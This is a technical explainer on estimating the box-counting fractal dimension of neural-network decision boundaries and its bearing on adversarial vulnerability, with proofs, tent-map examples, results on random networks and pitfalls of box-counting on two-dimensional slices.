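# Box-counting dimension of classifier decision boundaries and its relation to adversarial vulnerability

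## Decision boundaries, adversarial perturbations and fractal dimension

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Its decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. A small, well-chosen change to a picture can move it across that surface, changing the label even though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers have looked for the cause of this weakness in the shape of the boundary. One measure of shape is fractal dimension, which describes how fast the visible detail of a set grows under magnification. Box-counting is a popular way to estimate it.

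### Input space and the decision boundary

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color channel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. If these numbers are used as coordinates, each image is a point in the input space, whose dimension n is the number of coordinates. With this scaling, the possible CIFAR-10 images lie in a 3,072-dimensional cube of side 1, whose longest diagonal is √3,072, or about 55.4.

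A neural network computes a score for each class and assigns the label of the class with the highest score. This divides the input space into label regions, which meet where the top two scores tie. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes with scores f_i and f_j as the set of inputs x where f_i(x) = f_j(x). With more than two classes, only the part of this set where f_i and f_j exceed all other scores matters, because ties between lower scores don't affect the label. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary without scores. A point belongs to it if, for every ε > 0, two points with different labels lie within distance ε of that point. For an ordinary network, the two definitions give the same surface, except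 in the unusual case where two scores tie throughout a solid region. The second definition also applies to classifiers that have no scores.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes inputs with two coordinates, x and y, and always gives class A a score of 1 and class B a score of x² + y². It picks class A inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and class B outside it. The scores tie on the circle, so the decision boundary is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional input space.

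### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial distance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r to an input x, chosen so that the classifier gives x + r a different label. The size of r is commonly measured with either the l2 norm or the l∞ norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. The adversarial distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters its label, measured in the chosen norm.

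A point's distance to the boundary depends on the norm. In the circle example, the point (0.6, 0.6) lies about 0.849 from the center, so its l2 distance to the boundary is 0.151. Its l∞ distance is 0.107, because adding 0.107 to both coordinates moves it to the circle and no smaller maximum change per coordinate would reach it. The two norms can differ much more in many dimensions. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, the change has an l∞ length of 0.004 and an l2 length of 0.217.

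The perturbations that fool networks are far smaller than the noise that networks tolerate. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, perturbed images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a small network misclassify every digit in the sample. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half were still classified correctly. The decision boundary can therefore lie very close to an input in a few directions and far away in most others.

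An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial perturbation, usually by following the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input. Any perturbation it finds gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.3, the distance is at most 0.3, but a better attack might have succeeded with 0.2. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. They address this by running many attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each input, which gives a tighter upper bound but not necessarily the exact distance.

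According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), determining whether a network resists every perturbation within a given radius is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases quickly. Mixed-integer optimization, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can settle the question for some networks. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that when such a search finds no adversarial input, this proves that none exists within the radius, which a failed attack cannot do. For large networks, reported distances to the decision boundary are nearly always upper bounds, so a comparison between two networks partly reflects how well the attack worked on each.

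Adversarial training trains a network on inputs perturbed to cause errors, so that it learns to resist such perturbations. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 90.8% but raised accuracy under l2 perturbations of length 0.25 from 1.9% to 79.9%.

### Dimension by counting boxes

Covering a line segment of length 1 takes 2 boxes of side 1/2, 4 of side 1/4 or 8 of side 1/8, so halving the side doubles the count. A filled square of side 1 takes 4, 16 or 64 boxes of the same sizes, so halving the side quadruples the count. The count grows by a factor of 2¹ for the line, 2² for the square and 2³ for a cube, and the exponent in each case is the shape's dimension.

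The exponent in this procedure need not be a whole number. Schleicher's *Hausdorff Dimension, Its Properties, and Its Surprises* uses the Koch curve as a first example. The construction starts with a straight segment and replaces its middle third with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle, leaving four segments, each a third as long as the original. Repeating this step on every segment without end produces a curve made of four copies of itself, each shrunk by a factor of 3. Shrinking the boxes by a factor of 3 therefore multiplies the count by 4, so the dimension D must satisfy 3^D = 4. This gives D = ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26, which lies between the dimension of a line (1) and that of a filled square (2).

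The general definition does not need exact copies. Lay a grid of boxes of side ε over a bounded set and let N(ε) be the number of boxes that meet it. The box-counting dimension is

D = lim (ε → 0) ln N(ε) / ln(1/ε),

provided that the limit exists. In other words, N(ε) grows roughly as ε^(−D) when the boxes shrink. The ratio in the formula converges slowly. If N(ε) = 10 ε^(−D), then at ε = 0.001 the ratio still exceeds D by a third. In practice people plot ln N(ε) against ln(1/ε) and read off the slope, which the constant 10 does not affect. They can only do so over the scales that they have measured, a limitation that Gneiting, Ševčíková and Percival (2011), in *Estimators of Fractal Dimension*, stress for real data of every kind. The slope over a limited range of scales is the apparent dimension, and it can differ from the limit.

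Hausdorff dimension, the other common definition, allows covering pieces of unequal size, so it never exceeds the box-counting dimension. It can be smaller, as with the rational numbers between 0 and 1, which have box-counting dimension 1 and Hausdorff dimension 0.

A smooth decision boundary in an n-dimensional input space has box-counting dimension n − 1. It looks flat under enough magnification, so covering it takes about as many small boxes as covering a flat sheet with n − 1 dimensions. Trained networks have boundaries of this dimension because they compute smooth or piecewise linear functions. A boundary between two solid regions cannot have a lower dimension, just as scattered points cannot divide a plane in two, and it cannot have a dimension above n because it lies inside the input space. The dimension of a fractal boundary falls between these two limits, which are 3,071 and 3,072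 for CIFAR-10.

Fractal boundaries do occur outside machine learning. Physicists study basin boundaries, which separate the starting states of a system that lead to one outcome from those that lead to another. *Metamorphoses of a photon sphere* (2017) uses the same criterion and counts a basin boundary as fractal when its dimension exceeds that of the space minus one. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes a boundary of dimension 1.8 in a two-dimensional system, and *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) describes one of dimension 3.82 in a four-dimensional system.

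### Roughness, curvature, surface area and flat pieces

Gneiting and colleagues treat fractal dimension as a measure of roughness. In this sense, a decision boundary is rough if its apparent dimension is above n − 1. Three other quantities are also often called "roughness" or "complexity", but each can change while the dimension stays the same.

Curvature is how fast a smooth boundary bends away from its tangent plane at a point, in a given direction. A circle of radius 1 has curvature 1 and a circle of radius 0.01 has curvature 100, but both have dimension 1, because a short enough arc of either is nearly straight. The Koch curve doesn't straighten at any scale, so it has no tangent and its curvature is undefined. High curvature does not by itself put a boundary close to an input. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) points out that how easily one can fool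 a classifier at an input depends on the distance to the boundary and not on its shape, although the two seem to go together in neural networks.

Surface area is the size of the boundary, measured in n − 1 dimensions. A smooth boundary can still have a large area if it has many gentle waves. Burfitt and colleagues estimated area from the proportion of sampled points that lie very near the boundary. Among convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, they found that those that did better on new images had smaller boundaries. They conclude that "smoother decision boundaries lead to better performance", but they measured only area, which doesn't establish whether the larger boundaries were rougher.

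Rectified linear units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them has a decision boundary made of flat pieces joined at edges. A boundary with many pieces need not be rough because, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note, a smooth function can approximate the network at scales larger than the pieces.

Two curves can have the same number of straight pieces, the same length and the same true dimension but differ in roughness, and this difference can show in their box counts over only a limited range of box sizes. After six steps, the Koch construction gives a curve of 4⁶ = 4,096 straight pieces, each 1/729 long, with a total length of about 5.6. A regular polygon with 4,096 sides, each also 1/729 long, has the same number of pieces and the same length. Both have true dimension 1, because boxes much smaller than 1/729 meet only straight lines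 and a few corners. For box sizes between about 1 and 1/729, however, the box counts of the unfinished Koch curve rise with a slope of about 1.26, while those of the polygon rise with a slope close to 1, as for a circle.

### Why a rough boundary might matter

The hypothesis to test is that a boundary that folds at every scale passes close to more inputs, and so leaves more of them open to small perturbations. Geometry gives this some support. When the box width shrinks by a factor of 729, the number of boxes needed to cover a straight segment grows 729-fold, while the number needed to cover the Koch curve grows 4,096-fold. If inputs were spread evenly over the space, more of them would share a small box with the rougher boundary, and the share within ε of it would fall only as ε^(n−D), where n is the dimension of the input space and D is the box-counting dimension of the boundary.

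Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, bound a two-label classifier's errors under attack using the probability that an input lies near the decision boundary. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most r. Let B be the probability that a random input has a point within distance r that the classifier labels differently, and let E be the classifier's ordinary excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. Under attack, its error rate exceeds that same lowest rate by between (E + B)/2 and E + B, for every such classifier and every distribution of inputs. A large enough increase in B must therefore raise errors under attack, whatever the boundary's shape.

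In an early paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might be very improbable and yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that almost every test input has one nearby. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier on the number line that labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and swaps the labels for rational numbers. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set, but every number has mislabeled neighbors at arbitrarily small distances. If the decision boundary is defined as the set of points with both labels arbitrarily close by, it is the entire line and has dimension n = 1, the maximum possible. A classifier that labeled every number by its sign would have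 a single boundary point, with dimension 0.

Tanay and Griffin ask why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, and measurements provide little evidence that networks do. Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary in 50 perpendicular directions around each of 100 test images. They found that its distance from the image grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which they take as evidence against isolated adversarial inputs.

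The weaker claim is that more folding at the relevant scales brings the boundary closer to real inputs. This is harder to settle, because real inputs are not spread evenly and extra folds can also bend the boundary around them, leaving it farther away. In an experiment in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), a classifier that labels each point by its nearest training example had a more complicated boundary than the trained networks but was much more robust.

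## The true dimension of a neural network's decision boundary

Tanay and Griffin's classifier, which swaps its labels on the rational numbers, has a boundary of the highest possible dimension, n. No finite network built from the usual units can compute this classifier. Such a network's boundary has dimension n − 1, whatever its size and training, unless two class scores tie throughout a solid region. The proof depends on the type of unit.

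### Networks of rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is on if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is positive, and off otherwise. For all network inputs that turn on the same units, each unit computes either zero or an affine function (a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant), so every class score is affine too. These inputs satisfy one linear inequality per unit, so they fill a polyhedron, a convex region with flat walls. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, and therefore finitely many such regions. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) proves that the polyhedra fit together face to face and fill the whole input space.

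Within one region, the difference between two scores, f_i − f_j, is affine. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) lists the possibilities: the zeros of the difference form a flat piece of dimension n − 1, or there are none, or they fill the whole region. Leaving the last case for later, the boundary consists of a finite number M of flat pieces. Inside the unit cube that holds the images, one flat piece meets at most C ε^(−(n−1)) boxes of side ε, where C depends only on n. The whole boundary meets at most M times as many, so

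ln N(ε) / ln(1/ε) ≤ (n − 1) + ln(M C) / ln(1/ε).

The last term goes to zero as ε does, however large M is, so the dimension is at most n − 1. A boundary between solid regions cannot have a lower dimension, so the dimension is exactly n − 1. Convolution and max-pooling, the other standard operations in image classifiers, are also piecewise linear, so the same argument covers them.

The last term need not be small at the scales people measure. With a million pieces, boxes of side 0.001 and C = 1, it equals 2. Although the limit is certain, the slope of a log-log plot at these scales can be almost anything between n − 1 and n.

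### Networks of tanh or logistic units

The tanh and logistic functions are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. GELU and SiLU, which are common in newer networks, are also analytic. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so f_i − f_j is too. Mityagin's *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (2015) proves that the zeros of such a function have Hausdorff dimension at most n − 1, unless the function is zero everywhere.

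At a zero of f_i − f_j, the derivatives cannot all vanish, because then the Taylor series would vanish and the function would be zero everywhere. If k is the lowest order at which some derivative is nonzero, then some derivative of order k − 1 (the function itself if k = 1) is zero at the point but has a nonzero gradient there. By the implicit function theorem, the zeros of that derivative form a smooth (n − 1)-dimensional surface near the point. Every zero of f_i − f_j therefore lies on such a surface, and countably many of these surfaces contain all the zeros.

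A countable union determines the Hausdorff dimension but not the box-counting dimension, which is why the two dimensions differ for the rational numbers. *Truncation in Besov-Morrey and Triebel-Lizorkin-Morrey spaces* (2020) shows that finitely many surfaces are enough inside a bounded cube. The number of boxes therefore grows no faster than ε^(−(n−1)), as for ReLU networks.

Smoothness alone does not rule out a fractal boundary, because any closed set, including the Koch curve, is the zero set of some infinitely differentiable function. The zero sets of analytic functions are more constrained, but they can still cross themselves, as the two lines where xy = 0 do. According to Burfitt and colleagues, such crossings have probability zero in a two-class network with smooth units trained by gradient descent from random weights.

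### Ties that fill a region

In a ReLU network, two scores can tie throughout a region. If every unit in the last hidden layer is off there, each score equals the constant of its output unit, so two classes with the same constant tie at every input in the region. The set of ties then has dimension n there. Grigsby and Lindsey show that almost all choices of weights and constants avoid degenerate layers, and an exact match between two freely chosen constants likewise has probability zero. These results do not rule out such ties in a network designed without output constants, because all its scores are zero wherever the last hidden layer is off.

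If two scores in an analytic network are equal throughout a solid region, they are equal everywhere. This happens, for example, when the two output units have identical weights.

Software usually breaks a tie by choosing the first tied class, which gives the whole tied region one label. If we define the boundary by labels rather than scores, only the edge of that region can belong to the boundary, and its dimension is again n − 1.

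### A million crossings from twenty layers

The tent map folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. It sends x to 2x up to 1/2 and to 2 − 2x above that. Two ReLU units compute it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Each additional layer of two units can apply T to the previous layer's output, which doubles the number of straight segments in the graph. After L layers, the graph zigzags between 0 and 1 in 2^L segments, each of which crosses the height 1/2 once. If the classifier chooses class A above 1/2 and class B below, its boundary consists of 2^L points spaced 2^(−L) apart. Twenty layers, with 40 units in all, give 1,048,576 boundary points.

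The true dimension of this boundary is 0, which is n − 1 for one input coordinate. But every box wider than the spacing of about 0.000001 contains a crossing, so the count at box side ε is 1/ε and the slope of the log-log plot is 1, the dimension of the whole line. The count levels off at 1,048,576 and the slope falls to 0 only when the boxes are smaller than the spacing. Someone who stopped at boxes of side 0.00001 would see a perfectly straight plot over five powers of ten and estimate the dimension as 1 instead of 0, the largest possible error for a set on a line.

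A small change of weights produces a fractional slope. If 3 and 6 replace the 2 and 4 in the formula, the first layer maps the middle third of the interval outside the range from 0 to 1. Each later layer does the same to the middle third of every remaining piece, as in the construction of the Cantor set. There are still 2^L crossings, one in each piece that remains after L layers. The number of boxes needed doubles each time their width is cut to a third, so the slope is ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 down to a width of 3^(−L). With 20 layers, the original and modified networks both have 40 units, 1,048,576 crossings and a true dimension of 0, but their apparent dimensions are 1 and 0.63 respectively. If the classifier has n inputs and ignores all but one, each of these dimensions increases by n − 1.

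Montúfar and colleagues (2014) extended this kind of folding to n inputs, and *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) gives the full construction. If each of k hidden layers folds every coordinate into p segments, the network has p^(nk) regions. Smooth networks can look just as rough. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, an introductory essay, explains that they can look "very un-smooth on human scales", as a fast sine wave does.

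### How many pieces trained networks have

The tent networks depend on carefully chosen weights, and training rarely seems to find similar ones. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that the number of regions stays far below the maximum throughout training, even when the network is trained to memorize data and more regions would help.

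Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the output of a ReLU network with n_1, …, n_L units in its hidden layers has at most (n_1 + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) straight segments along any line. They also trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions with a known number of segments, with an error of at most 0.02 everywhere. The networks needed 108 units to fit four segments and 150 to fit eight, whereas the tent construction makes eight equal segments from six units. None of the networks tested, which had up to 192 units, could fit 24 segments.

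In more than one dimension, the comparison uses a bound quoted in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025). A layer of m units can cut n-dimensional space into at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m. The same formula limits how many pieces the next layer can cut each region into, so the bounds for the layers multiply. Three groups counted every region in small trained networks: Qi and colleagues on points with random labels, Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, on three clusters of points, and Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, on two interlocking spirals.

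| Experiment | Inputs | Units per hidden layer | Regions after training | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piwek and colleagues | 2 | 30, 30 | 1,915 | 217,156 |
| Qi and colleagues | 2 | 32, 32, 32 | 41 to 4,229 | 148 million |
| Qi and colleagues | 3 | 32, 32, 32 | 6,163 to 12,209 | 165 billion |
| Gaines and Bi | 5 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 5 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The shortfall comes from depth, because later layers cut only some of the regions that earlier ones made. With a single layer of 16 units and five inputs, Gaines and Bi found the maximum of 6,885 regions in nearly every run. The regions also lie close together. In the networks with 5 million regions, the shortest path between the two most distant ones crosses only about 71 walls. In the 20-layer tent network, a path from one end to the other crosses more than a million.

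Harder tasks do not necessarily produce more folds. Qi and colleagues found the fewest regions, 41, when they used 10,000 randomly labeled points, the largest set they tested. The network had started with about 1,150 regions and failed to form a useful boundary, so the low count reflects a failure to learn rather than a simple solution.

These are counts of regions, and a region contains at most one flat piece of the boundary between two given classes. Piwek and colleagues counted the boundary pieces themselves and found an average of 377 on the spirals. Training on noisy inputs reduced the average to 272, and adversarial training to 259. Both methods also raised accuracy from 93.6% to more than 99%, so the smaller counts may partly reflect a better fit to the spirals.

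Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted linear regions on a plane through three images from different classes. An ordinary classifier trained on handwritten digits had 12,817 regions, and one trained on pictures of clothing had 78,178. The clothing network was also more than twice as large, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference.

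A boundary with few pieces can still look rough. After four steps, the unfinished Koch curve has 256 pieces and keeps a box-counting slope of about 1.26 over an 81-fold range of box widths. A boundary with 377 pieces could do the same, depending on how the pieces are arranged. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not measure this arrangement.

### Random networks of infinite width

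Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that some networks have fractal boundaries whose dimension rises with depth, which seems to contradict the dimension argument. They study untrained networks, with weights and constants drawn at random from normal distributions. The inputs lie on a d-dimensional sphere, so a smooth boundary has dimension d − 1. They scale the weights to give the output a variance of 1, then let the number of units in every hidden layer go to infinity. In this limit, the output is a Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The boundary is the set of inputs where the output equals a threshold u.

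One function, κ, determines the geometry. With one hidden layer, κ(cos θ) is the correlation between the outputs at two inputs separated by an angle θ. Each further layer applies κ once more. What matters is how fast the correlation falls as two inputs start to separate. If 1 − κ(1 − t) shrinks like t^β for small t, with β below 1, then a network with L hidden layers has a boundary of Hausdorff dimension

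d − β^L.

This holds with positive probability for every threshold. It cannot hold with certainty, because the output may never reach the threshold.

Step units, which output 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, have β = 1/2. In the simplest case, where the constants are zero, two inputs separated by an angle θ fall on opposite sides of a random unit's threshold with probability θ/π, so κ(cos θ) = 1 − θ/π. For small angles, t = 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so the correlation falls by about √(2t)/π, and the exponent is 1/2. The dimension is therefore d − 2^(−L). On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, this is 1.5 with one hidden layer, 1.75 with two and 1.999 with ten. The box-counting dimension is at least as high.

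ReLU, logistic and tanh units have β above 1, and their boundaries have dimension d − 1 even at infinite width. Depth changes the size of the boundary instead. Its expected size, measured in d − 1 dimensions, is

ω κ′(1)^(L/2) e^(−u²/2),

where ω is the surface area of the unit sphere in d-dimensional space (2π for d = 2). The slope κ′(1) is the spectral parameter that separates three regimes. If it is below 1, the boundary shrinks exponentially with depth (the low-disorder regime). If it equals 1, the expected size stays constant (sparse), and if it is above 1, the size grows exponentially (high-disorder).

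When the constants are zero, κ′(1) is the average of σ′(Z)² divided by the average of σ(Z)², where σ is the unit's function and Z is a standard normal variable. This gives about 0.15 for logistic units, 1 for ReLU and about 1.18 for tanh, so each falls in a different regime. A deep random tanh network thus tends to have a very large boundary, but its dimension is no higher than that of a small boundary.

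Di Lillo and colleagues checked the theory with simulations on a two-dimensional sphere. With step units, the measured length of the boundary kept growing as they refined the grid, and deeper networks had longer boundaries. Refining the grid did not have this effect with ReLU units. To produce all three regimes with one family of units, they used σ(x) = e^(−ax²/2), for which κ′(1) = a²/(2a + 1). Setting a to 1, 1 + √2 and 9 gives κ′(1) values of 1/3, 1 and about 4.3. As predicted, the lengths shrank with depth in the first case, stayed constant in the second and grew in the third, but in the third they fell below the predicted values at large depths. The simulation left out frequencies above 1,536, which carried much of the boundary's detail at those depths.

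The fractal result requires infinite width. In a finite network, each step unit in the first layer changes its output only at one flat surface. Between these surfaces, the first layer's output is constant, and so is the output of every later layer. The labels can therefore change only on these surfaces, so the boundary has dimension n − 1. Later layers only determine which of the surfaces separate different labels.

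A wide finite network can still approximate the fractal over a limited range of scales. If the biases are zero, a great circle on the sphere crosses the surfaces where m first-layer units switch on or off about every π/m radians. With 1,000 units, the spacing is about 0.003 radians. The boundary can look fractal at larger scales but consists of flat pieces at smaller ones.

The theorem concerns untrained networks. Di Lillo and colleagues remark that ReLU networks have fractal boundaries in the "lazy training" regime, in which the weights barely move from their initial values, but they leave the details to future work. Like the theorem, this remark applies to the limit of infinite width. A finite ReLU network remains piecewise linear after training, so its boundary still has dimension n − 1.

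### The smallest meaningful scales

The smallest change to a stored digital image is one brightness step (1/255) in one color channel, which sets a lower limit on the scales that matter. Box widths from 1 down to 1/255 cover about eight halvings, or 2.4 powers of ten. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* points out that a single step might carry an image across several boundaries. Folds at that scale can therefore affect an image's label, but stored images cannot be used to trace their shape because none lies between the two ends of the step.

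A program can feed a network numbers that no image file contains, and then the limit is floating-point precision. Between 1/2 and 1, numbers in the standard 32-bit format are 2^(−24) apart, or about 0.00000006. The 16-bit formats that speed up many networks are much coarser, with a spacing of 1/2,048 in half precision and 1/256 in bfloat16. The bfloat16 spacing is barely finer than a brightness step.

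Limited precision can erase folds. In exact arithmetic, a tent network with 30 layers has about a billion crossings, half of them between 1/2 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, every input in that half is a multiple of 2^(−24). Each layer removes one binary digit from the fraction, so after 25 layers the output is exactly zero for all of these inputs. They therefore all get the same label, and the computed network has no crossings between 1/2 and 1.

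Rounding can also create detail. Where two scores differ by less than the rounding error, the computed label may flip back and forth between neighboring inputs. At small box sizes, the count then reflects a speckled band instead of a thin surface, which pushes the apparent dimension toward n. Gaines and Bi had to allow for similar errors when they counted regions, so they slightly relaxed the inequalities that decide whether a neighboring region exists.

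Any measured excess over n − 1 in a finite network of these kinds is therefore an apparent dimension, and it has no clear meaning without the range of box sizes over which it was measured. A slope of 1.3 on a two-dimensional slice might come from boxes between 1/8 and 1/200 of the brightness scale, where it describes folds that separate real images. The same slope from boxes a millionth as wide could be a rounding artifact.

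## Box-counting on a two-dimensional slice of input space

Boxes that cover the decision boundary are easy to count on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. A smooth boundary normally appears on the slice as a curve of dimension 1, and no set in a plane has a dimension above 2. The dimension measured on a slice may not describe the whole boundary, unless the classifier has only two inputs and the slice is therefore the whole input space.

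### The procedure

A starting point c and two directions u and v determine the plane. The plane can pass through three images, as it did when Muthivhi and van Zyl counted linear regions. Then u points from the first image to the second, and v is the part of the direction from the first image to the third that is perpendicular to u. If u and v have length 1, distances on the slice equal l2 distances in the input space, so box sides and adversarial perturbations have the same units.

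The slice is a square of side L, divided into m × m cells. The classifier labels the input at the center of each cell, and the program marks a cell if its label differs from that of the cell to its right or below it. The program then covers the marked cells with boxes k cells wide, which have side length ε = kL/m, counts the boxes, and repeats this for a series of box sizes.

```
for each cell (i, j) of the m × m grid:
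    x = c + L((i + 0.5)/m − 0.5) u + L((j + 0.5)/m − 0.5) v
    label[i, j] = class of x

for each cell (i, j):
    mark it if label[i, j] differs from label[i+1, j] or label[i, j+1]

for k = 4, 8, 16, ..., m/8:
    for several shifts of the box grid:
        count the k × k boxes that contain a marked cell
    N[k] = the smallest of these counts

for each pair of neighboring sizes:
    local slope = log2(N[k] / N[2k])

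if the local slopes agree over a range of sizes:
    fit log N[k] against log(1/k) over that range
    report the slope and the range
```

For a CIFAR-10 slice with L = 8 and m = 1,024, this takes about a million classifications. The cells are 0.008 wide and the box sides run from 0.03 to 1, a range that includes 0.25, the l2 length of the perturbations that Paiton and colleagues used. This gives only six box sizes to fit, but fits in other fields often use as few. *On application of fractal analysis to cranial sutures*, a study of the joints between skull bones, had five to seven usable sizes per plot.

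In *Estimating fractal dimensions*, Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021) describe calculating a fractal dimension in practice as a "difficult, error prone process". As a cautionary example, they cite a series of studies that wrongly put the fractal dimension of the entire climate system at about 3.

### A smooth curve with a slope of 2

Suppose a classifier with two inputs chooses class A above the curve y = 0.1 sin(2πx/0.001) and class B below it, for x between 0 and 1. The curve is smooth, so its dimension is 1. But it oscillates 1,000 times between the heights −0.1 and 0.1. A box of side 0.01 is ten periods wide, so the curve passes through every box in a band of height 0.2. For boxes of side ε around this size, covering the band takes 1/ε columns of 0.2/ε boxes, or 0.2/ε² in all, so the slope of the log of the box count against log(1/ε) is 2.

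This holds for box sides from about 0.2 down to 0.0005, which is half a period. Smaller boxes can fit between neighboring strands of the curve. There are 2,000 nearly vertical strands, each 0.2 high, so the count is about 2,000 × 0.2/ε = 400/ε and the slope returns to 1. Both formulas give 800,000 at ε = 0.0005.

| Box side ε | Boxes | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
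| 0.001 | 200,000 | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | about 3.9 million | 1.29 |
| 0.00001 | about 40 million | 1.01 |

A single line through all five points has a slope of 1.59 and accounts for 98% of the variation in log N (R² = 0.98). The Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself, has nearly the same dimension, ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.585, so the fitted slope alone is not enough to distinguish this smooth curve from a fractal. The difference appears in the local slopes, which fall from 2 to 1 for this curve but would stay near 1.59 for the fractal.

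These counts are for the exact curve, but a label image with too few cells can miss the oscillation altogether. If the image is 1,000 cells wide, every column samples the curve at the same point of its period, and the boundary appears as a straight horizontal line, which gives a box-counting slope of 1. An image 1,024 cells wide shows 24 gentle waves instead of 1,000 steep ones. At 2,048 cells, neighboring columns sample the curve on opposite sides of the axis, and marked cells fill roughly two-thirds of the band. Labeling the slice again at twice the resolution is therefore a useful check, since the counts for boxes of the same side length should stay the same.

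### Boxes that are too large or too small

Large boxes usually raise the slope when the boundary spreads across the slice. A circle that just fits inside the image meets 1, 4, 12, 28, 60, 124 and 252 boxes when the grid has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 boxes per side. The first local slope is 2, as for any curve that enters all four quadrants, and the rest are 1.58, 1.22, 1.10, 1.05 and 1.02. A line fitted to all seven points has a slope of 1.29, higher than the dimension of the Koch curve.

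Klinkenberg (1994), in *A Review of Methods Used to Determine the Fractal Dimension*, advises leaving out the counts for one and four boxes, which lowers the slope for the circle to 1.09. Douglass (2025), in *Automated Box-Counting Fractal Dimension Analysis*, uses no boxes wider than an eighth of the figure, and that rule gives the circle a slope of 1.06.

If the boundary occupies only a small part of the slice, large boxes lower the measured slope. Bouda, Caplan and Saiers (2016) point out in *Box-Counting Dimension Revisited*, a study of shrub roots, that one box covers the entire object once the boxes are larger than it is. The count then stays at 1 and the slope is 0.

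Very small boxes can also lower the slope. Once each data point has a box to itself, shrinking the boxes further does not raise the count. Klinkenberg therefore advises against using boxes close to the resolution of the data. However, coarse cells do not always lower the result. Klinkenberg cites tests in which thinning out the data raised the measured dimension in some cases and lowered it in others.

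Thick boundary lines raise the slope, because boxes narrower than the line cover a filled strip. If a program marks the cells on both sides of a horizontal boundary, the line is two cells wide. Averaged over all grid positions, a line w cells wide meets (w + k − 1)/k rows of boxes k cells wide. For w = 2, that is 2 rows when k = 1, 1.5 when k = 2 and 1.25 when k = 4, so the local slopes are about 1.42 and 1.26 instead of 1. A line one cell wide meets one row at every box size and gives the correct slope. Marking a cell only when its right or lower neighbor differs keeps most lines thin, although some diagonal ones are still two cells wide.

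### Grid position and the edges of the image

The definition of dimension uses the smallest number of boxes that cover the set, but a program counts the boxes that the set meets in one particular grid. Bouda and colleagues call the difference quantization error, and it can only raise the count. In their illustration, a simple branching root meets six boxes in one position of the grid, four after a shift, and three after a shift and a rotation.

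The effect on the slope depends on which counts rise most. A segment of length 1 needs two boxes of side 1/2 or 64 of side 1/64. If the grid is slightly misaligned, the counts are 3 and 65. The extra box raises the first count by 50% but the second by less than 2%, so the slope between the two sizes falls from 1 to 0.89. Extra boxes concentrated at the small sizes would raise the slope.

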